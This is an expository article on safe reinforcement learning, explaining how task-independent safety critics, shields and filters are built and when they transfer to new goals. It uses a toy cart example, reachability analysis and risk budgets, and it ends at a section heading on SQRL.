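# Task-independent safety critics and shields in reinforcement learning, and how they transfer to new goals

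## Separating safety from the goal

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's control software, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Some trials end in accidents, such as a walking robot falling over or a drone hitting a wall, and a large literature on safe reinforcement learning studies how to reduce them. The simplest method is to include a penalty for accidents in the reward, so that one policy learns both to do the task and to avoid danger. The alternative is to keep the knowledge of what is dangerous in a separate component, such as a safety critic or shield, which checks the actions that a goal-seeking policy proposes and replaces the dangerous ones. This component need not refer to the goal, so it is natural to expect that, once learned, it will still protect the agent when the goal changes, but this inference depends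 on more assumptions than it first appears to.

### Decisions, rewards and goals

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the dynamics, that is, the probability of each next state given the present state and action. A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing an action in each state. What the agent tries to maximize is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

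G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, explains that for an agent that acts ten times a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to looking about two seconds ahead. A policy's value function gives the expected return from a state if the policy chooses every action. The Q-function gives the expected return if the agent first takes a given action and then follows the policy.

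In a toy example, a cart runs along a row of numbered cells. Its state is a pair (x, v), where x is the cell and v is the speed, which can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. At each step the controller changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1, and the cart then moves forward by as many cells as its new speed. The track ends after cell 9, so the cart falls off if x reaches 10 or more. The goal is a cell where the cart should stop. The reward is 1 at the step when the cart comes to rest there, which ends the run, and 0 at every other step.

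Starting at rest in cell 0, the quickest way to stop at cell 4 takes four steps, through (1, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 1) to (4, 0). The quickest way to stop at cell 9 takes six, through (1, 1), (3, 2), (6, 3), (8, 2) and (9, 1) to (9, 0). With γ = 0.9, the value of the starting state is therefore 0.9³, or about 0.73, when the goal is cell 4, and 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, when it is cell 9. The cart, the track and the starting state are the same in both cases, so the difference in value comes only from the goal.

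Many learning methods train both an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the value of the actor's choices and so provides the signal for improving it (*Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems*, 2025). An ordinary critic is thus tied to one reward. To serve several goals, the learner needs the goal as an additional input. A goal-conditioned policy chooses its action from both the state and the goal, so a user can pick the goal at test time. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) credits the general approach to Schaul and colleagues, who in 2015 trained a single Q-function over states, actions and goals. According to the survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), these functions generalized strongly to new goals. That result concerns reaching goals and leaves open whether the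 agent stays safe on the way.

### Failure and what guards against it

A safety requirement starts from a failure set, the states that the system must never enter. For the cart, these are the states with x of 10 or more. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) describes such a set by a function of the state that is positive inside the set and zero everywhere else. For the cart, this function can be the number of cells past cell 9.

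A state can be outside the failure set and still be unsafe. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) gives the example of a drone that has hit nothing yet but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. The cart at (8, 3) is also going too fast. Full braking cuts its speed to 2, but it still rolls to x = 10. From (8, 2), braking takes it to (9, 1), and braking again stops it at (9, 0). The safe set contains the states from which some behaviour avoids failure forever, so it includes (8, 2) but not (8, 3). For the cart, these are the states where x + v(v−1)/2 is at most 9.

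A safety critic takes a state and an action and estimates either the probability of future failure or the margin of distance from it. It is trained much like an ordinary critic, but with a failure signal in place of the reward. At (8, 3), a correct safety critic outputs 1, meaning certain failure, for all three possible actions. At (8, 2), it outputs 1 for coasting, which carries the cart to x = 10, and 0 for braking, provided that the controller keeps braking afterwards. These values do not depend on where the cart was supposed to stop.

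A safety estimate prevents nothing unless something acts on it. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol et al., 2026) describes a safety filter as a component that watches the system and intervenes only when necessary to keep the state inside a provably safe set, otherwise leaving control to the nominal controller. Learned filters lack this proof. A shield, in the stricter sense, is a safety filter that engineers compute from a model and a formal specification. If the cart is at (6, 2) and the task policy proposes to accelerate, the cart would reach (9, 3), where it is still on the track but failure is unavoidable. The filter therefore has to intervene at (6, 2), one move before anything visibly goes wrong. Coasting would take the cart to (8, 2), where it can still avoid failure, so a good filter allows it.

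Methods differ in what the filter substitutes for a rejected action. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) splits the agent into a task policy, which learns only to maximize the task reward, and a recovery policy, which learns only to lower the estimated risk and takes over when that risk passes a threshold. For the cart, "always brake" would be a good recovery policy.

### Why keep the two apart

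One reason to separate safety from the task is that it saves work. A policy that is both safe and good at its task is hard to find, and Hsu and colleagues call it cumbersome to repeat the search for each new task. If engineers can design the safety filter without knowing the task, they only have to do that work once. Anyone training a task policy afterwards can use an ordinary learning algorithm and ignore safety, because to the policy, the filtered system behaves like a different system in which failure can't occur.

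The other attraction is fewer accidents during learning. Thananjeyan and colleagues describe a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If it tips the carton over, somebody has to wipe up the milk and put the carton back, and the robot gathers no experience until then. A single policy trained on both the task and safety has to compromise between trying many things to learn the task and trying few to stay safe. With a critic trained beforehand on recorded accidents, which may come from quite different tasks, the task policy can learn with fewer accidents of its own. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) took this further by training the critic on one task and using it to constrain learning on another.

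Recent methods still separate safety from the task. In *FAITH* (2026), the task policy maximizes its return in the filtered system, and its reward has no safety term. *SEVI* (2026), a method for real-world reinforcement learning, keeps the pairing of safety critic and recovery controller but also triggers the controller when the critic's estimate is too uncertain.

Recent work on agents that receive their task only at test time gives another reason to separate safety from the goal. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. Their agents included one that steered a simulated quadcopter and a language model that handled customer-relationship tasks. The safe teacher was about as easy to imitate as the other on the training tasks, but considerably harder on new ones.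 Each agent used a single policy for both task and safety, so the result is not direct evidence against a separate critic. If anything, it makes one more appealing, because a fixed failure set might be the part of safety that does not have to be worked out again for each task.

### What can differ between training and use

The phrase "a new task" is imprecise, and experiments on transfer often change more than the goal. *Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes multi-goal learning, where the reward varies with the goal, from multi-task learning, where each task is a separate decision process with its own dynamics. This distinction matters a good deal for safety. The table lists five possible changes to the cart example, made one at a time, and shows whether any sequence of actions can still avoid a fall from each of two states.

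| What changes | In the cart's world | Cart at (8, 2) | Cart at (8, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | original cart and track | can stop | falls |
| Goal or reward | stop at cell 9 instead of cell 4 | can stop | falls |
| Task policy | a different policy proposes the actions | can stop | falls |
| Dynamics | the brake responds one step late | falls | falls |
| Failure set | the track ends one cell sooner, so x = 9 is a fall | falls | falls |
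| Body | a stronger brake can take 2 off the speed | can stop | can stop |

A new goal changes neither verdict, because the calculation uses only speeds and distances, not the goal cell. Delayed brakes can change the verdicts, however. If the cart coasts into (8, 2) and the controller orders full braking, the speed stays at 2 for one more step, which carries the cart to x = 10 before the brake takes hold. The state (8, 2) looks the same as before, so a critic trained on the old brakes still assigns a value of 0 to braking there.

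Researchers have deliberately tested some of the larger changes. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) varies the failure set. Its filter receives the constraint in words, and in a block-stacking task the constraints differ only in which block they name. *CrossSafe* (2026) varies the robot's body. Its tests leave one of five kinds of robot arm out of training at a time, then run the filter on that arm. The Franka Panda arm has seven joints and the other four kinds have six, so a filter trained without it has to output a movement for a joint that never occurred in its training. On the left-out arms, the filter overrode 9.2% of control steps, and the measured force fell from 179.6 to 102.9 newtons. Changing the body usually changes the dynamics too, as the cart's stronger brake does, and may add actions for which an old critic has no estimate.

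### The argument for transfer

With these pieces in hand it is possible to write the argument out. A safety component that was learned under some goals will protect the agent under a new goal, and leave it able to do its job, if the following all hold:

1. Failure means the same thing under every goal.
2. The dynamics are the same in use as in training.
3. The critic's estimate holds for whichever policy proposes the actions.
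4. The critic's training data include states and actions like those that the new goal calls for.
5. From every state that the filter lets the agent enter, there is a way back to safety.
6. The actions that the filter permits still suffice to reach the goal.

The set of states from which the agent cannot avoid failure depends only on the dynamics and on what counts as failure, so it stays the same if they do. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) build their method on this in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*. They treat safety as independent of the agent's goals, and add that the dynamics usually do not depend on the goals either. They compare this to hikers, who can cross unfamiliar ground at little risk because their knowledge of how to avoid falling is general.

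The argument so far concerns the true danger, but a learned critic only estimates it, under particular conditions that include the policy that acts after the current action. For example, braking at (8, 2) leads to (9, 1), where braking again stops the cart and coasting sends it over the end. The correct estimate for the first braking action therefore depends on which policy chooses the next action. Premise 3 is the claim that this dependence does no harm when the critic is used with a new task policy.

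Transfer also depends on the training data. The quickest run to cell 4 never goes past that cell, so a critic trained only on such runs has no experience of the far end of the track, where the run to cell 9 spends its last four steps. The same problem can arise even when training is entirely about safety. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) points out that a cautious policy may never grasp the bag it is supposed to move. A critic trained only on that policy's data gets little training on actions such as dragging the bag across the table, which it will have to judge in use. Hess and colleagues list insufficient coverage among the general problems of data-driven control, chiefly because data on rare, dangerous situations are hard to collect.

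A correct warning prevents an accident only if premise 5 also holds. Thananjeyan and colleagues say their method keeps the agent away from probable violations if the critic is correct and running the recovery policy lowers the risk. Recovery is easy in some systems; a slow wheeled robot, for example, can just stop. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues deliberately chose two systems in which doing nothing also ends in failure, a cart balancing a pole and a simulated drone.

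The last premise is about usefulness. A robot that never moves from a collision-free resting position will never collide, but Hsu and colleagues note that some customers would be dissatisfied with it. A filter is permissive if it blocks few harmless actions, and how permissive it has to be depends on the goal. If a cautious filter keeps the cart out of every cell past cell 7, the cart can still stop at cell 4 in the same four steps as before, but it can never reach cell 9.

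## Safe sets and shields computed without a goal

The safe set does not depend on the goal because its definition involves the states, actions, dynamics and constraint, but no reward. In *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) call a set of states safe and invariant if no state in it violates the constraint and every state in it has an action that leads to a state in the set. The union of two such sets is also safe and invariant, because the action that worked for a state in its original set still works in the union. The largest safe set is the union of all such sets.

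### The reachability value function

Reachability analysis turns this definition into a calculation. It starts from a margin h(s), a number that is negative in the failure set and zero or positive elsewhere. For the cart, h = 9 − x, the number of cells of track still ahead. The value V(s) is the smallest margin that the system will ever have after starting from s, if the controller always acts as safely as possible. It satisfies the recursion

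V(s) = min{h(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))}

where f(s, a) is the state that follows s after action a. The smallest margin is either the present one or the smallest one still to come, and the controller picks the action that makes the latter as large as possible. The largest safe set consists of the states where V is at least 0. (Li and colleagues, like Ganai and colleagues, use the opposite sign, so that positive values mean failure.)

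The usual way to solve the recursion is to start with V = h and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until V stops changing. For the cart at (7, 3), V starts at the present margin, 2. The first update accounts for one step ahead and lowers V to 0, because the best action is to brake, which leads to (9, 2), where the margin is 0. The second update accounts for two steps and lowers V to −1, the margin at (10, 1). Further updates change nothing, because from there the cart can stop. So V(7, 3) = −1, which means that although the cart still has two cells ahead of it, it will overshoot the track by at least one cell whatever the controller does.

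The same reasoning gives a formula for every state. A cart at speed v that brakes as hard as it can rolls on for (v−1) + (v−2) + … + 1 = v(v−1)/2 cells, so

V(x, v) = 9 − x − v(v−1)/2

To check this against the recursion, take any moving cart. Braking leads to a state with the same V, coasting to one whose V is lower by v, and accelerating to one whose V is lower by 2v + 1. Braking is therefore always the safest action, and the formula holds. At (8, 2) it gives 9 − 8 − 1 = 0, so the cart can just stop on the last cell. At (6, 2), where V = 2, the three actions lead to these states:

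| Action at (6, 2) | Next state | V of the next state | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | (7, 1) | 2 | allow |
| Coast | (8, 2) | 0 | allow |
| Accelerate | (9, 3) | −3 | block |

The choice of V = h as the starting point matters, because the recursion has other solutions. A function equal to −100 everywhere on the track satisfies it too, and would condemn every state. To get a single solution that a learning algorithm can converge to, researchers add a discount factor. The version by Fisac and colleagues that Ganai and colleagues describe is, in the sign used here,

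V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ min{h(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))}

With discounting, V no longer marks the safe set exactly. Li and colleagues point out that, because of the discount, the learned function fails their definition of a safety filter. Discounting gives the present margin extra weight relative to the future one, so an unsafe state can get a positive value. In the cart example with γ = 0.7, the state (9, 2) has the value 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.7, and (7, 3) has the value 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × (−0.7) = 0.11. Because the value of (7, 3) is positive, a filter using this function would let the cart enter that state, from which it is certain to fall. With γ = 0.9 the value is −0.61, and the filter would correctly reject the state.

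A second difficulty is that an exact solution needs a grid over all the state variables, which Ganai and colleagues consider practical only up to about six variables. For larger systems, engineers train a neural network to approximate V, sometimes directly from camera images, but lose the guarantee. Li and colleagues recover it for small systems. They train a network, search for state-action pairs where it breaks the conditions for a safe set, retrain it on those pairs, and finally use a solver to prove that none are left. On four control tasks with three to six inputs each, an ordinary network always ended with an empty verified set, so a filter built on it would have blocked every action. A network that multiplies a state part by an action part kept a usable set, although it shrank by 10% to 33% in the final verification.

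### Shields from a specification

Computer scientists used formal logic to arrive at much the same object. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from two inputs. The first is a safety specification in temporal logic, a notation for statements about behaviour over time. For instance, G(level < 100) means that the level always stays below 100. The second is an abstraction, a coarse finite-state model that must include everything the real environment might do.

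Their running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the controller must leave the valve in each position for at least three seconds. The learner's task is to save energy, but it is not given the relationship between the heater's consumption and the water level.

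The synthesis treats this as a game. In each round, the environment picks any water level the abstraction allows, and then the controller opens or closes the valve. The controller loses if the play ever breaks the specification. An algorithm computes the winning region, which is the set of states from which the controller can always avoid losing, whatever the environment does. This is again the largest safe set, but with an opponent in place of known dynamics. The shield permits an action if it leads to a winning state for every possible environment move.

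The game for the tank has 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because at 94 litres the three compulsory seconds could add 6 litres and fill the tank to 100. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, since closing it at 3 could drain the tank. Computing the shield doesn't involve energy consumption, so the same shield would still work if the owner replaced the heater or decided to keep the tank as full as possible.

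Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, in that it blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction. The real environment may be milder, so a shield built from a crude model is safe but can block harmless actions. For example, if the engineers know only that the inflow is at most 2 litres a second, the shield blocks any action that would be unsafe at 2 litres, even if the pipe never delivers more than 1.2.

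A shield can act before or after the learner chooses an action. A shield placed before the learner gives it a list of permitted actions, which requires a learning algorithm that accepts such a list. A shield placed after the learner lets it propose any action and replaces unsafe proposals, so it also works with a finished policy that wasn't designed for a shield. When the shield replaces an action during training, the designer can either penalize the learner for the unsafe proposal or credit the proposal with the replacement's reward. If the proposal gets the replacement's reward, the final policy may well still propose unsafe actions, which is harmless as long as the shield stays on. In Alshiekh and colleagues' 15-by-9 grid world with a moving opponent, the learner found the best path only when proposals were credited this way and the learner ranked three actions, of which the shield executed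 the first safe one.

### When failure is a matter of chance

In many systems, every action carries some risk. A robot on a slippery floor, for example, could slide into a hazard from almost anywhere, so a shield that required zero risk would forbid every action. Probabilistic shields instead use the lowest achievable probability of failure. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) compute the probability that each action leads to a violation within the next k steps, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. They leave rewards out of the model because the calculation doesn't need them. Their shield blocks actions that are much riskier than the safest one available. This relative threshold always allows at least one action, but if k is small, the agent can still reach a state where even the safest action is risky.

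Until recently, using such a shield meant connecting specialised verification software to a learning program by hand. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that makes this connection. The user supplies a model of the safety-relevant part of the environment and a safety property, such as never touching lava. The library computes the risk of every action in every state once and stores the results. The user then sets a risk threshold and chooses whether the shield acts before or after the learner picks an action. If every action in a state exceeds the threshold, a shield that acts beforehand offers the least risky ones.

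In one test world, the agent has to cross slippery tiles beside lava, where it slips towards one side with probability 0.1. Agents shielded with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 earned high reward early and had few accidents. Unshielded agents eventually earned reasonable reward too, but kept falling into the lava throughout training. The library lists every state of the model individually, so it can handle only small state spaces, and users must write the model themselves for anything outside the grid worlds supplied with it.

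A threshold on the risk of single actions does not cap the risk of a whole run. An agent that takes 100 actions, each with a 1% chance of failure, has about a 63% chance of failing at least once. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) notes that an earlier probabilistic shield gave no formal guarantee for the resulting policy and could violate safety in practice. The paper's remedy requires the agent to track its risk, so it belongs with the budgets discussed below.

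### Does a filter cost performance?

A safe set that is the same for every goal may still keep an agent from doing well. A long-standing complaint about safety filters is that they hamper learning and limit what the final policy can achieve. Another is that when a task policy does not account for the filter, the filter repeatedly overrides its actions, which makes the system jerk back and forth (chattering).

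Suppose the cart's task policy always proposes to accelerate, and the filter brakes whenever the proposal would lead outside the safe set. From rest at cell 7, the cart moves to (8, 1). The next proposal would take it to x = 10, so the filter brakes and the cart stops at cell 8. It starts again, reaches (9, 1), and the filter stops it again. From then on, the filter overrides every proposal and the cart stays at the end of the track. The cart is safe, but it fails the task if the goal was cell 4.

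In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved that a filter need not cause any such loss in the long run. They call a filter perfect if it always outputs an action that keeps the system in the largest safe set, and leaves the policy's proposed action unchanged when that action already does so. The cart's filter, which brakes only when the next state would have a negative V, is perfect. They then treat the filter as part of the environment, so the policy may propose any action, but the system's movement and the reward depend on the action the filter outputs.

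The theorem has three parts. First, every run in the filtered process stays in the safe set, throughout training and under any policy. Second, a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes also converges on the filtered one. Third, a policy that is optimal in the filtered process performs as well as the best policy that never fails, provided it is run through the same filter.

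The last claim holds because the filter outputs only safe actions, and a policy can obtain any safe action by proposing it. Choosing the best proposal in the filtered process is therefore the same as choosing the best safe action in the original one. The two problems have the same Bellman equation, which defines the best achievable return from each state in terms of the best achievable return from the next. Since γ is below 1, that equation has only one solution, so the optimal values are equal. A policy's return in the filtered process is by construction the return of the actions the filter lets through, so a policy within ε of the optimum in that process is, with the filter applied, within ε of the best safe policy.

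This result assumes that the filter is perfect, that every training run starts inside the safe set, and that the dynamics and the reward do not change over time. It also assumes that rewards are bounded and that the learning algorithm's own requirements, such as sufficient exploration, still hold with the filter in place. Oh and colleagues conclude that engineers need to compute the filter only once for any number of task policies, provided that the dynamics and the failure set stay the same.

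The safety guarantee holds for any policy, including the cart's reckless one, but the performance guarantee holds only for a policy that has learned with the filter in place and found out what its proposals lead to. If a user gives a new goal to a policy trained without the filter and only then switches the filter on, the theorem still rules out failure but allows chattering. Removing a filter or shield after training is also risky. Könighofer and colleagues trained agents to play a two-player version of Snake, and in most of their experiments, policies that had learned behind a shield behaved less safely without it than policies that had never had one. Punishing the agents for blocked actions did not fix this.

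The theorem also does not cover the speed of learning. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues had agents cross a grid with lava, where the direct route to the goal is too risky. Unshielded agents settled on the direct route at once, while shielded agents took much longer to find the safe route.

Oh and colleagues tested their result in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks, with a small two-wheeled car. In the Goal task, the car drives to a fixed point among four pillars inside a square wall, and in the Circle task, it follows a circle as fast as it can without crossing the wall. They compared a filter that uses a learned value function with one that simulates up to 100 steps ahead to check that the car could still stop. They ran each method five times, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

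| Method | Violations while learning the task | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that simulates ahead | 0 on both tasks | equal to the unfiltered learner on Goal, clearly higher on Circle |
| Filter with a learned value function | some, but fewer than either method below | about equal to the unfiltered learner on both |
| Ordinary learner whose run ends at a violation | second most on Goal, most on Circle | reached its plateau within the allotted steps |
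| Constrained Policy Optimization, which limits expected cost | most on Goal, second most on Circle | lower within the allotted steps; caught up on Goal with longer training |

These results are good evidence that filtering need not reduce performance, but weak evidence about transfer. The two tasks have different sensor readings and failure sets, so each needed its own filter, and no filter was tested on a second goal. Oh and colleagues also chose the learned filter's threshold separately for each task, as the value that gave the highest return and the fewest violations, so the filter still depended on the goal through its threshold. The violation counts exclude any violations during the two million simulated steps used to train the safety policy beforehand.

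### What an imperfect filter does to the result

A learned filter can err in two directions, and the theorem fails differently in each. If the estimate of V at (7, 3) is one cell too high, the filter computes 0 instead of −1 and lets the cart enter. No task policy can then keep the cart from falling, so safety is no longer guaranteed.

If the estimate is one cell too low everywhere, the filter admits only states whose true V is at least 1. These states also form a safe set, though not the largest one, and the same proof holds for it. The trained policy is the best among all policies that stay inside this smaller set. As with any cautious filter, the loss depends on the goal. The quickest run to cell 4 is still allowed because it never visits a state with V below 5, but the cart can't rest on cell 9, where V = 0, without breaking the stricter rule.

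It therefore makes sense to judge filters by how much freedom they leave the agent. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews three kinds of filter that rely on a backup controller and compares them by the set of states in which each stays inactive.

### Budgets bring the goal back in

So far, the constraint has been that the agent must never enter the failure set. Much of safe reinforcement learning uses a softer constraint. In a constrained Markov decision process, each action has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent maximizes its expected return while keeping its expected total cost below a limit. Ganai and colleagues object that such a limit allows some violations and that choosing it takes tuning or familiarity with the environment. It also complicates transfer, because where the agent should incur the allowed cost depends on the reward.

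For example, a delivery robot might pass two narrow gaps on each trip. At each gap, it can take a safe detour or save time by going through, with a 10% chance of scraping the wall. The owner accepts an average of 0.1 scrapes per trip, which allows for one gap. On a morning trip, the urgent parcel is for the first stop, so going through the first gap earns 10 points and going through the second earns 2. On an evening trip, these values are reversed. A filter decides which gaps are open without seeing the goal or what the robot has done earlier in the trip.

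| Gaps that the filter leaves open | Points, morning | Points, evening | Expected scrapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 10 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Second only | 2 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Both | 12 | 12 | 0.2, over budget |

The best result within the budget is 10 points on either trip, and no row achieves it on both. Opening one gap at random on each trip averages only 6 points. A filter fitted to the morning's best policy is wrong for the evening, even though the dynamics, costs and budget are the same on both trips. This problem disappears when the budget is zero, because both gaps then stay closed on every trip. Oh and colleagues describe their absolute constraint as this limiting case.

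The filter in the example fails because it takes no account of what the robot has already spent. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, supply the missing quantity by adding the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at the full budget d and falls by the cost l of each action:

z_{t+1} = z_t − l(s_t, a_t), with z_0 = d

(This is the undiscounted form, which they used in their experiments.) Letting z fall below zero now counts as failure, so the budget has become an absolute constraint on a state that includes z. Suppose the robot incurs the expected cost of 0.1 for each gap it uses. In the morning it goes through the first gap, z drops to 0, and the filter blocks the second gap. In the evening it takes the first detour, which leaves it 0.1 to use on the second gap. It earns 10 points both times with the same filter. In general, the filter allows an action if the remaining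 budget covers the action's cost plus the least cost that the agent must still incur afterwards, and neither cost depends on the goal.

Sootla and colleagues set a stricter constraint than usual, since it must hold in every run and not just on average. If the robot's budget of 0.1 applied to actual scrapes, at 1 each, instead of expected ones, a single scrape would exceed it, and both gaps would have to stay closed. In their experiments on balancing a simulated double pendulum, methods that constrained average cost met the constraint by acting cautiously from some starting positions while taking risks from others.

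When the policy could not see z on the double pendulum, it became overcautious, left much of its budget unused and did worse at the task. On a simpler pendulum this hardly mattered, because every run started near the same position and so had used about the same amount of its budget at any given time. Including z in the state also allows some transfer between budgets. Policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, though a few runs exceeded their budget. Policies trained on random budgets between 5 and 100 kept to their limits better.

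The method's drawbacks are that each constraint adds a dimension to the state and that the agent can still exceed its safety budget during training. A follow-up, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), reduces such violations by adjusting the initial budget as training proceeds.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues apply a similar idea to a cap on the total probability of failure. Their agent keeps track of a safety level q, the probability of failure that it may still incur. With each action, it also assigns a level to every possible next state. The average of these levels, weighted by the probabilities of the states, must not exceed q, and no state's level may be lower than its own unavoidable risk. Suppose a scrape counts as failure and the robot starts with q = 0.1. If it enters the first gap, it has a 10% chance of reaching a state with level 1, which already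 contributes 0.1 to the average. The level after passing without a scrape must therefore be 0, so the robot may not enter the second gap. If it takes the detour instead, it can keep its level at 0.1.

They prove that every policy restricted by this shield respects the cap. They also prove that, when the shield uses the exact minimum risks, the best shielded policy is the best of all policies that respect the cap. They compute the shield from the safety dynamics alone, and the task policy uses the reward to decide where to take the allowed risk. They ran the shield on a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states and a cap of 1%.

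Their calculation requires known safety dynamics. *ProSh* (2025) keeps the risk budget but uses a learned safety critic to estimate the lowest possible cost of each action. If no action fits the remaining budget, the shield picks the one with the lowest estimated cost. The paper proves that if the critic is accurate to within ε, the agent exceeds its budget by at most a small additive amount.

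## Safety critics and the policies they assume

The shields in the previous section estimate risk assuming that the agent will then act as safely as possible, and they can block any action that would violate that assumption. A critic that learns from experience instead uses records of what a particular policy did next. Premise 3, that the critic's estimate holds for whichever policy proposes the actions, is false as stated, but a weaker version holds if the filter checks every step.

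### Two correct estimates for one action

Let I(s) be a failure label, which is 1 in the failure set and 0 elsewhere. An on-policy safety critic gives the probability of failure if the agent takes action a in state s and a policy π chooses every later action. It satisfies the Bellman equation

Q^π(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) E[Q^π(s′, a′)], where π chooses a′

Here s′ is the next state and E is the average over all chance events. If the agent has already failed, the risk is 1. Otherwise it is the average risk of whatever π does next. In the equation for the optimal safety critic, the least risky action takes the place of π's choice:

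Q*(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) E[min over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)]

The safest policy is at least as safe as any policy π, so Q* is never higher than Q^π. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) make the same point in terms of sets in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, where the states from which a given policy stays safe always lie inside the largest safe set.

When the cart at (8, 2) brakes, its failure probability is 0 if the policy that acts next always brakes, and 0.5 if that policy tosses a coin between braking and coasting. Always braking is the safest policy for this cart, so the critic that assumes it is also the optimal critic.

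| State and action | Optimal critic | Critic of the coin-tossing policy |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 2), brake | 0 | 0.125 |
| (6, 2), coast | 0 | 0.75 |
| (6, 2), accelerate | 1 | 1 |
| (8, 2), brake | 0 | 0.5 |
| (8, 2), coast | 1 | 1 |

The 0.125 arises because braking at (6, 2) leads to (7, 1), from which the cart falls only if the coin comes up "coast" three times in a row. Suppose a filter blocks every action that scores above 0.1. With the optimal critic, it allows braking and coasting at (6, 2) and braking at (8, 2). With the coin-tosser's critic, it blocks all five actions in the table, although a careful new task policy could take three of them safely. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter on-policy critic, which outputs 1 whenever there is any chance of failure. For the coin-tossing policy, it would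 output 1 in every row.

### Why the filter has to stay on

The optimal critic's equation contains no task policy, which makes it look better suited to reuse, but its score of 0 for braking at (8, 2) is correct only if the controller brakes again at (9, 1). If the filter checked only the first action and then left the coin-tossing policy alone, the cart would fall half the time despite that score. If the filter stays on, it blocks coasting at (9, 1), which scores 1, and brakes instead. In general, an action with a score of 0 leads to a state where some further action also scores 0, so the filter can require such an action at every step. When it does, the estimate holds for any task policy.

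So, Serlin and colleagues proved in *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (2023) that a safety critic works even when the policy it assumes is not the safest one. They take an arbitrary policy, compute the worst margin it will ever reach from each state, and use that function to filter a different policy. The filter keeps the new policy safe from at least every state where the old policy was safe on its own. *Safety on the Fly* (2024) relies on the same result. It distinguishes the design policy, whose value the filter uses, from the nominal policy, which the filter corrects. It computes the value while the system runs by simulating the design policy a limited time ahead.

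A poor design policy can still make the filter too restrictive. Suppose the cart's critic assumes a policy that always coasts. Any moving cart eventually falls under that policy, so the critic counts only a cart at rest as safe, and the filter never lets it start moving. So and colleagues reduce this problem by repeatedly treating the filtered controller as a new policy, learning its critic, and filtering again. In the cart example, braking at speed 1 brings the cart to rest, which the first critic counts as safe, so the filtered controller brakes there. The next critic therefore counts speed 1 as safe wherever the cart is still on the track, which makes braking at speed 2 worthwhile. After three rounds, the filter has recovered the whole safe set. For a point whose controller sets its acceleration, So and colleagues needed two rounds to cover nearly all of the true safe set.

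Where chance is involved, an agent can still run a high risk of failure with the filter always on, because small risks add up over a run. Suppose a shortcut carries a 5% risk of a crash, and the policy that the critic assumes never takes it. Even the optimal critic scores the shortcut at 0.05, because it assumes the agent returns to safe behaviour straight afterwards. A threshold of 0.1 therefore allows the shortcut every time, however often the agent takes it in pursuit of a new goal.

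Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, worked out how far this can go. Their filter hands control to a backup policy whenever the proposed action is riskier than the backup's own action by more than η. They proved that, with an exact critic and any task policy at all,

risk of the filtered policy ≤ risk of the backup policy + η/(1 − γ)

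where both risks are discounted failure probabilities from the start of a run. With η = 0, the filtered policy is at least as safe as the backup. With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.001 can add up to 0.1 to the risk, and a tolerance of 0.01 can add up to 1, which is no guarantee at all. A filter that has to serve unknown task policies therefore needs either almost no tolerance or a record of the risk already taken, as in the budget methods of the previous section.

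Wagener and colleagues also argue for comparing an action with the backup instead of with a fixed threshold. At (8, 3), where the cart is bound to fall, every action scores 1. A fixed threshold therefore rejects them all, while the comparison allows them all because none scores worse than the backup. They also show that, among the filters that achieve the lowest possible risk, the one built on the optimal critic gives the agent the most room to explore before it intervenes.

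### SQRL, a critic that constrains its own policy

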